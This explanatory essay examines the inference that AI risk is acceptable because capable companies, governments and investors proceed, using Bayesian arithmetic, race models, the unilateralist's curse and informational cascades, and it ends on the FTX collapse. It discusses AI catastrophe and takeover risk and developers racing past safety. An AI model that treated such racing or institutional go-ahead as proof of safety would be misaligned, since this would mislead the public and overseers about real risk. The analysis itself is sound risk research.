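# Inferring that a risk is acceptable because capable institutions went ahead

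## What is the inference, and who makes it about AI?

When people cannot examine a risk themselves, they often infer that it is acceptable from what institutions do. They assume that engineers must have inspected a bridge that is open to traffic, and that somebody must have run trials on a drug that a pharmacy sells. The general argument is that capable, well-funded institutions went ahead and had every means of finding out whether there was a danger, so someone must have checked and the risk must be acceptable. People who reason this way have usually seen no test results and know only that the institution acted.

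People now apply the inference to artificial intelligence. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the episode left lawmakers, investors and ordinary readers asking why companies would race to build something that their own staff think could destroy everyone. The comforting answer, by this inference, is that AI can't really be so dangerous, or the companies wouldn't be building it.

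Spelled out, the argument starts from one observation, that a capable institution went ahead, and adds four premises:

1. The attention premise: the institution considered this particular risk.
2. The competence premise: its check could have found the risk if the risk was there.
3. The responsiveness premise: it would have stopped or changed course had the check come out badly.
4. The shared-standard premise: a risk the institution accepts is also acceptable to the people who bear it.

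The inference works backwards from the institution's decision to go ahead. A responsive institution would not have gone ahead after a check with a bad result, so there was no bad result. An attentive and competent institution would have checked, and its check would have revealed any serious risk. The risk is therefore either absent or small enough for the institution to accept, and by the shared-standard premise, it is acceptable to everyone else too.

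The argument needs all four premises, so doubts about them compound. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is only about 66% (0.9^4). If a premise fails, the decision to go ahead loses much or all of its value as evidence that the thing is safe. Safety then has to be judged some other way, but the failure doesn't show that the thing is dangerous.

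### Boarding an airliner

Almost everyone who boards an airliner makes this inference without having read the maintenance log. They are right to, because airliners make a great many flights, crashes are public, investigators study them, a regulator can ground a whole fleet, and the crew is on board too. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker notes that death rates from transport, industrial and domestic accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers, who used accident statistics to work out which rules and design changes to adopt. So a passenger could cite some evidence for each premise of the inference.

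Still, one premise can fail while the others hold. Suppose a new alloy in the wing weakens in a way no earlier metal did, and nobody at the manufacturer, the airline or the regulator has thought to check for it. They would have found the flaw and grounded the plane if they had looked, so only attention has failed. Competence fails if they inspect the wing every month with an instrument that cannot detect cracks as fine as the ones that matter. Responsiveness fails if the scan shows the crack and the inspector reports it, but a manager with a full flight and no spare aircraft lets the plane leave anyway. Or everyone might do their job properly, find a small but real chance of a crash, and accept it because the airline earns fares on every flight and has insurance. The passengers, or the people who live under the flight path, might not accept the same odds.

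Managers at very capable firms sometimes let known problems through. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book against building superintelligent AI, cites Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The crashes killed 346 people, and the article blames them on flaws that management knew about and downplayed. Both firms were giants of competitive industries and still are. A company's skill at making things is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it stops when it finds a problem.

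### The companies and what they publish

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These systems can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, executives at the first three have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, and Musk has warned of it for over a decade. Meta and several Chinese companies also build large general-purpose models.

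These developers publish a fair amount about their own checking. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for (help with making biological weapons, say) and what safeguards it will then apply. A system card is released with a particular model and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report is broader, giving the developer's own assessment of how much danger its models pose and the reasoning behind it. Third-party evaluation is a test or review of a model by a body other than its developer, such as a government institute or a non-profit. The law now requires some disclosure, and the law firm Baker McKenzie refers to detailed disclosures that developers of the most powerful models must publish.

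Someone who reads these documents and evaluates the tests in them is not making the inference, or at least needs it less, but everyone else has to rely on it.

### Who reasons this way

*Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a small study for the British government, found ordinary people making this inference. Thinks Insight & Strategy held two rounds of online focus groups, a week apart, with 35 people and asked what makes them trust products in general and AI in particular. Participants mostly relied on whether the brand was well known or whether friends and family used the product. One man said that when buying a phone from a brand he trusted, doubt wouldn't even enter his mind. Participants assumed that products are checked and tested, and had little interest in the details. They also assumed that somebody would "inspect" AI products, but did not specify who should do it or what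 the inspectors should look for.

A sample of thirty-five people can show how the reasoning goes, but not how common it is. The participants were also more careful where the stakes felt high. They said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive, and many wanted to see other people use self-driving cars first. Australian survey figures suggest that many people reject the inference outright when the institution is a technology company. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that only 23% of Australians trust such companies to ensure AI safety, and that 74%, when forced to choose, worry more about too little regulation than too much.

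Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, comes closest among public figures to stating the premises aloud. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes his answer to fears of a takeover: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." This is almost word for word the responsiveness premise, and "realize" implies attention and competence too. LeCun has also defended the competence premise directly. In a passage that the writer Luke Muehlhauser quotes and answers, he argued that disaster would take "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety at all. He told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests and put a thousand people in it.

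Pinker gives the strongest form of the inference. He argues that stories of AI catastrophe require humans who are gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet "so idiotic" that they would give it control "without testing how it works". In his view, people use what they learn from accidents to improve rules and designs, and he cites a century of falling death rates as proof. This argument doesn't require trusting the good character of companies. Anyone who thinks AI will be an exception needs to explain why this process would fail.

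Pinker's figure of a 95% fall means that the earlier rates were at least twenty times as high. Capable institutions were going ahead then, too, with railways, factories and cars. Anyone who inferred from this that the products were safe would have been wrong by today's standards, because people learned to make them safe largely by watching them fail. LeCun similarly says that airliners took decades of fine-tuning to become very safe. In a 2016 interview reprinted by Obsolete, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that people "developed planes first and then took care of flight safety". This is a reasonable guide to how technologies improve, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a decision to go ahead shows that someone has already checked the risk. It also offers little comfort about an accident so large that nobody could learn from it afterwards.

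*Company heads would not build something that could kill them too.* This version appeals to self-preservation. The people who run AI companies, and their thousands of employees, have families and would die along with everybody else, and their money would not save them. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), by the researcher Katja Grace, explains why this reassures less than it seems to. Grace imagines someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet, who thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the model that threatens humanity. This person values humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as their own career. To them, a 1% chance of losing that future is therefore less bad than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would set their career back by more than that, so they deploy. The downside shrinks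 further if they also expect a rival to deploy anyway.

Most people who thought their work was nearly certain to kill them would stop, so a company head's decision to keep building AI is decent evidence that they do not expect to die of it soon. It is poor evidence against a risk of 5 or 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has kept building while giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios reported. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun but disagrees with him about most of this, writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that when uncertainty about a future danger is very large, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution in time. He also recalls thalidomide and the fossil fuel companies, cases in which firms profited while other people bore the harm. Even without deceiving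 themselves, firms in that position may accept risks that the people exposed to them would not.

*Governments would have stepped in.* States ground aircraft and pull drugs off the market, and they can find out things that the public cannot, so their restraint seems to be evidence that a risk is acceptable. LeCun again gave a version of this argument in an interview that Gizmodo Australia excerpted. He said that society has "a lot of checks and balances", that rules and laws keep the economy from going haywire, and that "it will be the same thing for AI". He was predicting that the checks would come, so someone who concludes that governments have already put them in place goes further than he did.

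Vice President JD Vance was less sure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that the columnist Ross Douthat asked him on a podcast whether the government could intervene to stop an AI danger that had got out of control. "I don't know," Vance replied, and he wondered whether China would pause if the United States did. One remark doesn't settle what a government would do, but it bears on the premise that a government will act on a danger it knows about. Vance had plainly thought about the danger, yet he doubted the response. Even an attentive and well-informed government can hold back for fear of a rival.

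*Investors and large customers have done their homework.* This version assumes that nobody puts billions into a company without due diligence, which is true, but due diligence covers what can happen to the money. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) quotes Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, on whether a company might end civilization: "That isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings." Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worries far more about operational or security failures, like the faulty software update that cost the security company CrowdStrike a good part of its market value. This makes sense for an investor, who cannot hedge against the end of the world. Some of the reasoning even undercuts the inference by treating danger as good for revenue, since companies and governments will have to buy more AI to defend themselves if it is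 that dangerous.

A few interviews can't establish what investors in general think, and the investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that investors are "all over the map". But if Sarma's description is typical, investors may be excellent at checking and their decisions may still provide no evidence about extinction, because they never looked into it. (A more careful argument is based on whether market interest rates show signs of expected upheaval, rather than on what investors say they checked.) Among large customers, Taylor reports a poll of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit in 2023, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, in which 42% said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. Saying AI has that potential is a weak claim, and the executives could answer the poll without investigating the risk. Even so, a big firm's AI contract doesn't show that its chief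 executive has concluded there is no danger.

### Two arguments it resembles

The inference is easy to confuse with an appeal to expert opinion, which rests on what experts say. On AI the difference is large. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Someone reassured by the conduct of companies and investors would be worried if they deferred to these researchers instead. "The people who know about this aren't concerned" may sound like a report of expert opinion when it is a guess about opinion based on conduct.

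The other neighbouring argument is "others will do it anyway". If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Musk in June 2025, saying he had dragged his feet on AI for fear of making the Terminator real, then "came to the realization that it's happening whether I do it or not" and preferred to be a participant. This is a reason to go ahead *even if* the risk is unacceptable, and it includes no claim that AI is safe. The responsiveness premise therefore fails for an institution that acts on this reason. Outsiders who hear a company argue like this should take less reassurance from its decision to proceed.

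The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that the modest remedies proposed by one prominent figure in the industry are "not the response of someone who genuinely believes" civilization may soon be at risk. This resembles the inference, since it judges what the industry really believes by what its people are prepared to do. The article then argues that the companies could not stop if they wanted to, because employees would defect, investors would sue and China would continue. If so, the first argument is much weaker, because companies that cannot stop would act much the same whether or not they believed the warnings.

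## How much does one decision to go ahead tell an outsider?

An outsider learns nothing from a company's decision to go ahead if the company would have done so whatever its tests showed, and learns a lot if it would have stopped at any sign of danger. Most companies are somewhere in between, and outsiders can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence, to put a number on how much they learn.

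Evidence should strengthen a belief only to the extent that the evidence is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. Here the evidence is the company's decision to proceed. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the company proceeds if the product is safe, divided by the chance that it proceeds if the product is dangerous. If the ratio is 1, the decision is not evidence either way. The updated odds that the product is safe are the prior odds (the odds before any news of the decision) multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

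Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an outsider starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is unacceptably dangerous to release, which means odds of 4 to 1 that it is safe. The developer releases 95% of safe models and holds back the other 5% because of false alarms or for reasons unrelated to danger. A careful developer might release only 20% of dangerous models. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so a release raises the odds of safety to 19 to 1 and lowers the chance of danger to 5%. If rivals were close behind and the developer would therefore release 80% of dangerous models, the ratio would be about 1.2, and the chance of danger would fall only to about 17%. If the developer would release 95% of dangerous models too, the outsider's estimate should stay at 20%.

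| Share of dangerous models the developer would release | Likelihood ratio of a release | Chance of danger after a release | Chance of danger after a decision to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 5% | 80% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 17% | 50% |
| 95% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

Outsiders usually don't know which kind of developer they are dealing with. Someone who finds the 20% developer and the 80% developer equally plausible should use the average, 50%, which gives about 12%.

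Even the careful developer's decision only lowers the figure to 5%, which nobody would accept from an airline. Going from 20% to one in a million takes a likelihood ratio of about 250,000, so the developer would have to let through fewer than one dangerous model in 260,000. It's hard to imagine any institution's single decision being that reliable. Air passengers can also rely on the record of a very large number of earlier flights, so they don't need a single decision to be that reliable.

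### The premises as probabilities

Three of the four premises determine how often a developer releases a dangerous model. To avoid releasing one, the developer must consider the risk (attention), run a check that finds the danger (competence) and then hold the model back (responsiveness). If each of these happens 90% of the time, given the ones before it, the developer holds back about 73% of dangerous models, and the outsider's probability that a released model is dangerous is about 6%. If the check finds the danger only half the time and the other two stay at 90%, that probability is 13%. The likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − *acr*), where *a*, *c* and *r* are the chances that attention, competence and responsiveness hold. If any of them is zero, the ratio is 1, however high the others are.

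This is why a developer's technical talent can reassure people more than it should. If a developer acts on bad results only half the time, improving its tests from 90% to 99% reliable, which might take years, lowers an outsider's estimate of the chance that the risk is unacceptable only from 13% to 12%.

The shared-standard premise is different because it concerns what counts as dangerous. Suppose that half of the releases the public would call unacceptable look fine to the developer, which gets the revenue and bears little of the harm. The developer goes ahead with 95% of those and 20% of the rest, or about 58% of all the releases the public would call unacceptable. The outsider again ends up at 13%, even if all of the developer's checks worked as intended.

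### Decisions to stop

For the developer under pressure, a release lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to 17%, while a decision to hold back raises it to 50%. The effects differ because stops are rare. In the example, this developer goes ahead 92% of the time, so the outsider already expects a release and learns little from it. Pressure can also prevent stops for trivial reasons. If the developer would hold back only 1% of safe models, because every delay loses it customers, then a decision to hold back raises the estimate to 83%.

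In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so a delay was presumably expensive for either company (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). An outsider who knew nothing else should have given this delay, and Anthropic's release pause of November 2026, more weight than a release on schedule.

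Companies can also hold a model back for reasons other than danger. According to The Next Web, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. A commenter in the forum discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* called this "a very strong signal", since Anthropic might have lost revenue and market share, but granted that others could see it as a clever publicity stunt before the share sale. If withholding a model is good advertising, the company loses little by doing it, and the likelihood ratio shrinks.

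How much a halt tells an outsider also depends on what has stopped. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release a model called Model 2, but its staff were using the model "heavily" for coding and for generating data. The improvement over Mythos was also smaller than the previous jump. The lack of release plans is weak evidence of danger, because a company could easily have commercial reasons for keeping a modest improvement to itself.

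### When any one of several can act

So far the outsider has been watching one particular developer. Often, though, the outsider learns only that some developer has gone ahead, which is much weaker evidence.

One decision to go ahead can tell an outsider little about what others in the same position thought. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century there were virtually no wild rabbits there, though many people were in a position to introduce them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin could act alone, so it didn't matter how many other landowners would have thought this a bad idea.

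In the paper's model, several agents each estimate the value of an initiative with some random error, and an agent acts if its own estimate is positive. The agents all care only about the common good, and their errors are as likely to be too low as too high. The group is still biased towards action, because one agent with a positive estimate is enough for the initiative to go ahead. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time, and with four agents the chance that at least one does is about 50%. This is called the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the item's value.

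Suppose five developers decide independently whether to release a certain kind of model, and, as in the earlier example, each would wrongly release a dangerous one 20% of the time. All five hold back in only 33% of dangerous cases (0.8^5), so at least one goes ahead in the other 67%. If the model is safe, at least one developer almost certainly releases it. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5 in favor of safety, and learning that someone went ahead lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 14%. If the outsider had picked one careful developer in advance, a release by that developer would have lowered it to 5%.

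If the outsider also knew that the other four had looked at the same question and declined, the one release would be alarming: on these numbers, danger would be over 99% likely. But a refusal usually leaves nothing for outsiders to notice. (If all five went ahead, that would be far stronger evidence of safety, provided their judgements really were independent.)

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They describe several ways to follow it. The agents could share their data and reasoning, although this can be slow, they may not know who the others are, and in some cases the dispute is over whether to spread the information at all. Each agent could also ask what the initiative would be worth if their own estimate were the most optimistic, and act only if it still looked good. Under the paper's assumptions,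 with two agents, each should then require an estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero instead of merely a positive one, and with four agents the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

The group can become stricter and still release nearly all safe models. If each of the five developers in the example released only 5% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, the chance that at least one of them would release a given model would be 99% if it was safe and 23% if it was dangerous. An outsider who heard that someone had gone ahead could then put the chance that the model was dangerous at about 5%.

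The paper's last suggestion is that agents keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do, by following existing laws or customs, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when a large group of them agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in 1975.

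The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in collective action itself, when it mainly affects naive agents and those who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. The paper makes the same point about ideal agents but argues that real people probably can't do the calculation. An outsider would need to know whether the developer who went first made any such correction, and can rarely tell.

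The other objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought this was wrong. Bostrom and his co-authors raise this case and admit it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have done good historically. The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this as a concession that the record doesn't support them, which goes further than they did. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful counterweight. The objection has some force against the principle, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. Even if lone action does good on average, the fact that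 someone went ahead is weak evidence about any particular case.

The curse also works in reverse. When any one party can veto an action, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can, the most pessimistic party decides whether it goes ahead, so an outsider can infer little about the risk from a veto.

### When there is a prize for being first

The agents in that model all want what is best for everybody, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams mind losing. When *e* is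 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster in equilibrium (where no team gains by changing its safety level alone) is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), the risk falls to zero. More surprisingly, with *e* back at 1, the two-team risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's.

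In this model, no team can decline to build an AI, so every race ends with one, whether the risk was zero or 80%. An outsider who hears that a team has built an AI therefore learns nothing about how dangerous it was.

In other models, the racers can hold back, and sometimes they do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn the highest payoffs. Unsafe development is faster but carries a chance of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. When the prize is close and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, safe development wins out if the chance of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers drift into unsafe development even though they would all be better off developing safely. Below 33%, they also choose unsafe development, and it gives them the best collective payoff. (The model counts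 only the developers' payoffs, not the effects on bystanders.) When the prize is far off, safe strategies can win at much lower levels of risk, since steady income then matters more than speed. So competition doesn't always reduce safety in this model, but when the prize is close, a developer's decision to develop unsafely shows only that its own risk of a setback is probably below 78%.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with two profit-seeking firms. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or hold back, and if it is high, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. A decision to race would therefore be evidence that the danger isn't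 high. But the model assumes that the firms know how large the danger is and can see each other's progress. If they can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, shows how much depends on this. In its model, stopping is permanent, and the danger makes each firm want to stop if the other does. If the firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay and have little trust that the rival would ever stop, both carry on until disaster is certain. The paper opens with remarks made at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. According to The Next Web, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief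 science officer, has said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A firm that thinks this way may fully understand a danger and still proceed.

A firm may even go ahead when it expects to lose by doing so. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and beyond a certain market size firms keep racing even though the AI they are racing for has negative expected value to them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is a direct problem for the argument that company heads wouldn't build something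 that could kill them too.

More rivals can also lower the risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, this happens when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how competition might affect three labs as they go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen purely for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way.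 If every lab published its findings immediately, the race would end, since nobody could get ahead. But Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and sets the strength of competition so that the labs race at that speed. The model can therefore help explain such a race, but it isn't evidence that one is happening.

### People playing the race

Experiments provide much less evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Most played in pairs to the end of a race that lasted at least five rounds. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of losing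 everything rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The players knew these odds exactly, so their attention and competence were not in question, and the harm fell only on the player who took the risk. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time on average where the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time in each of the other two groups. For an outsider trying to tell whether the maximum was 10% or 90%, seeing one Unsafe choice would give a likelihood ratio of about 1.13 in favor of 10%. That would lower a 20% suspicion that the maximum was 90% to 18%. The ratio is rough because the researchers added the 10% group later and it had a different mix of nationalities, but it is close to the ratio for the example's developer under pressure.

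The researchers had predicted that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk would matter. They found neither effect. In further analysis, they found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had, which fits the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads. This link is weaker, and just misses statistical significance, when the analysis allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. The finding in the title is even less certain, because the effect of falling behind is significant in only one of the two full versions of the main analysis.

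Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of players from two to five, but its players were AI language models. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and the pattern differed between models. Models could recall the rules well but still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate their expected winnings, so it's unclear whether their choices reflect competitive pressure at all.

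## When many institutions go ahead, does the evidence add up?

People who are reassured by the conduct of AI companies usually have more than one company in mind. Several of the best-funded firms in the world are building the same kind of system, and it seems natural to count each as another check on whether the risk is acceptable.

Evidence from several institutions can add up when their judgements are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't make the same error likelier in another. In the earlier example, five developers each release 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, and an outsider starts with a 20% suspicion of danger. Each developer's decision to release is therefore 4.75 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If all five release the same kind of model and their judgements are independent, the outsider can multiply the five ratios to get about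 2,400. The odds of safety then rise from 4 to 1 to almost 10,000 to 1, and the chance of danger falls to about 0.01%. But if four of the developers adopted the fifth's judgement, the outsider can count only one ratio, and the chance of danger is 5%, the same as after a single release.

Even a little dependence between developers' mistakes removes most of the benefit of having several developers. Suppose 10% of dangerous models are dangerous in a way that none of the five developers' tests can detect. All five release those models, but they make their other mistakes independently, and each still releases 20% of dangerous models overall. The outsider who sees all five go ahead should now put the chance of danger at about 3%. If the shared blind spot covers only 1% of dangerous models, the chance is 0.3%, still about thirty times what it would be with full independence. Adding more developers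 with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

Independence also doesn't make weak evidence strong. If five independent developers under pressure would each release 80% of dangerous models, their decisions to release still leave the outsider with about a 10% probability that the model is dangerous. A single careful developer's decision to release would leave a lower probability.

### How a cascade starts

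Institutions can lose their independence by watching one another. An informational cascade is a sequence of decisions in which each actor follows earlier decisions and ignores its own evidence, so later decisions add no information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) argued that cascades can explain why groups conform and why mass behaviour can change suddenly. In this theory, a cascade can form even when nobody is stupid or timid.

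*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, gives the simplest version. People decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private test, which in this example gives the right answer 70% of the time. They see what everyone before them did, but not their test results, and they care only about making the right choice.

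Ann goes first and has only her own test, so she follows it. If she adopts, Bob can tell that her result was good. He adopts if his own is good too, but tosses a coin if it is bad, because the two results cancel out. If Bob also adopts, Carol knows that Ann's result was good and that Bob's probably was, which makes her 75% confident before she looks at her own test. A bad result would lower her confidence to 57%, so she should still adopt. Because she would adopt whatever her result, Dan learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him.

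If Ann and Bob had made opposite choices, their decisions would have cancelled out and Carol would have been in the same position as the first person to decide. But with these numbers, matching decisions have started a cascade after two people in 79% of cases and after four in 96%.

The survey gives a formula for the chance that the cascade is correct, *p*(*p* + 1)/(2(1 − *p* + *p*²)), where *p* is the accuracy of each test. With *p* at 0.7, this comes to about 75%, so roughly one cascade in four is wrong, however many people join it. A person acting alone would be right 70% of the time, so the crowd adds about five percentage points. If 25 people published their test results instead, the majority result would be right 98% of the time.

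A respected leader can make things worse. If Ann's test is right 71% of the time, slightly more often than everyone else's, Bob will defer to her instead of tossing a coin, and everyone after him will defer to her too. The crowd is then right only 71% of the time, because it relies on Ann alone. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, dealt with this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority.

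Cascades are also fragile, so a little contrary evidence can end even a long one. After a hundred people have adopted, the evidence behind them is still only what Ann and Bob supplied. Suppose someone publishes one more test, no better than the others, and the result is bad. Confidence falls from 75% to 57%, and the next person whose own result is also bad will refuse. Decisions then depend on private evidence again, and the crowd may switch to refusing.

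Abhijit Banerjee published a similar theory in the same year. In his model, people search for the one right point on a continuous scale, and some receive a tip that is either exactly right or completely uninformative. Only the exact point is rewarded, so people can do best by copying a predecessor's choice exactly, and the group can settle on the wrong point. According to the survey, this is unusual for choices on a continuous scale, because small differences between them normally reveal what people privately know and prevent a cascade.

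AI developers have more options than releasing a model or withholding it. They can restrict it to a few customers, add safeguards or wait a month. An outsider who asks only whether the company went ahead ignores some of the best evidence about what it found.

### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the classic experiment in 1997. They chose one of two urns at random. One held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*, so a single draw pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. Six participants took turns seeing one draw privately and then announcing a guess to the group, and they earned cash if they were right. Cascades formed in a little over 70% of the rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible, and some were wrong.

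Later work found that people give their own evidence too much weight and follow others less than they should. In 2010 Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 experiments of this type and looked at cases where, given how people had actually played, the best choice was to go against one's own draw and follow the others. Participants earned only 53% of the possible payoff in those cases, barely more than they would have by tossing a coin.

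This stubbornness costs the participants money, but it helps observers, because people who follow their own evidence reveal it. If Bob were slightly overconfident and always followed his own test, two adoptions in a row would justify 84% confidence instead of 75%. Real crowds may therefore be somewhat more informative than the theory suggests.

People who watch others' decisions can also count the same evidence more than once. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin modeled people who treat each earlier decision as if it rested only on that person's private evidence, and miss that the others were copying too. In the model, such people can become almost certain of something false, even in settings where fully rational people would learn the truth. They later ran an experiment with Weizsäcker in which each participant estimated the sum of all the private numbers drawn so far. When participants answered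 one at a time, they only had to add their own number to the previous answer. About three-quarters did so, and the rest counted some of the earlier information again. When four people answered at once, avoiding double counting was much harder, and the errors grew large.

In the example with 70% tests, someone who sees five people adopt and counts them as five independent results will be nearly 99% confident, when they should be about 75% confident. People who argue that "they can't all be wrong" often make this mistake.

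Bikhchandani and colleagues cite experiments in which even professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices over their own evidence. They also describe patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. People can copy refusals too, so a series of refusals is no better evidence of separate checks than a series of decisions to go ahead.

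### FTX

People often cite the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as a warning about investors who rely on each other's diligence. Private investors valued it at $32 billion in January 2022. They included the venture capital firm Sequoia, Singapore's state investor Temasek and a large Canadian pension fund for teachers. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them because billions of dollars of it had gone to a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. FTX went bankrupt, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. John Ray, who took over the company and had overseen Enron's liquidation, told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

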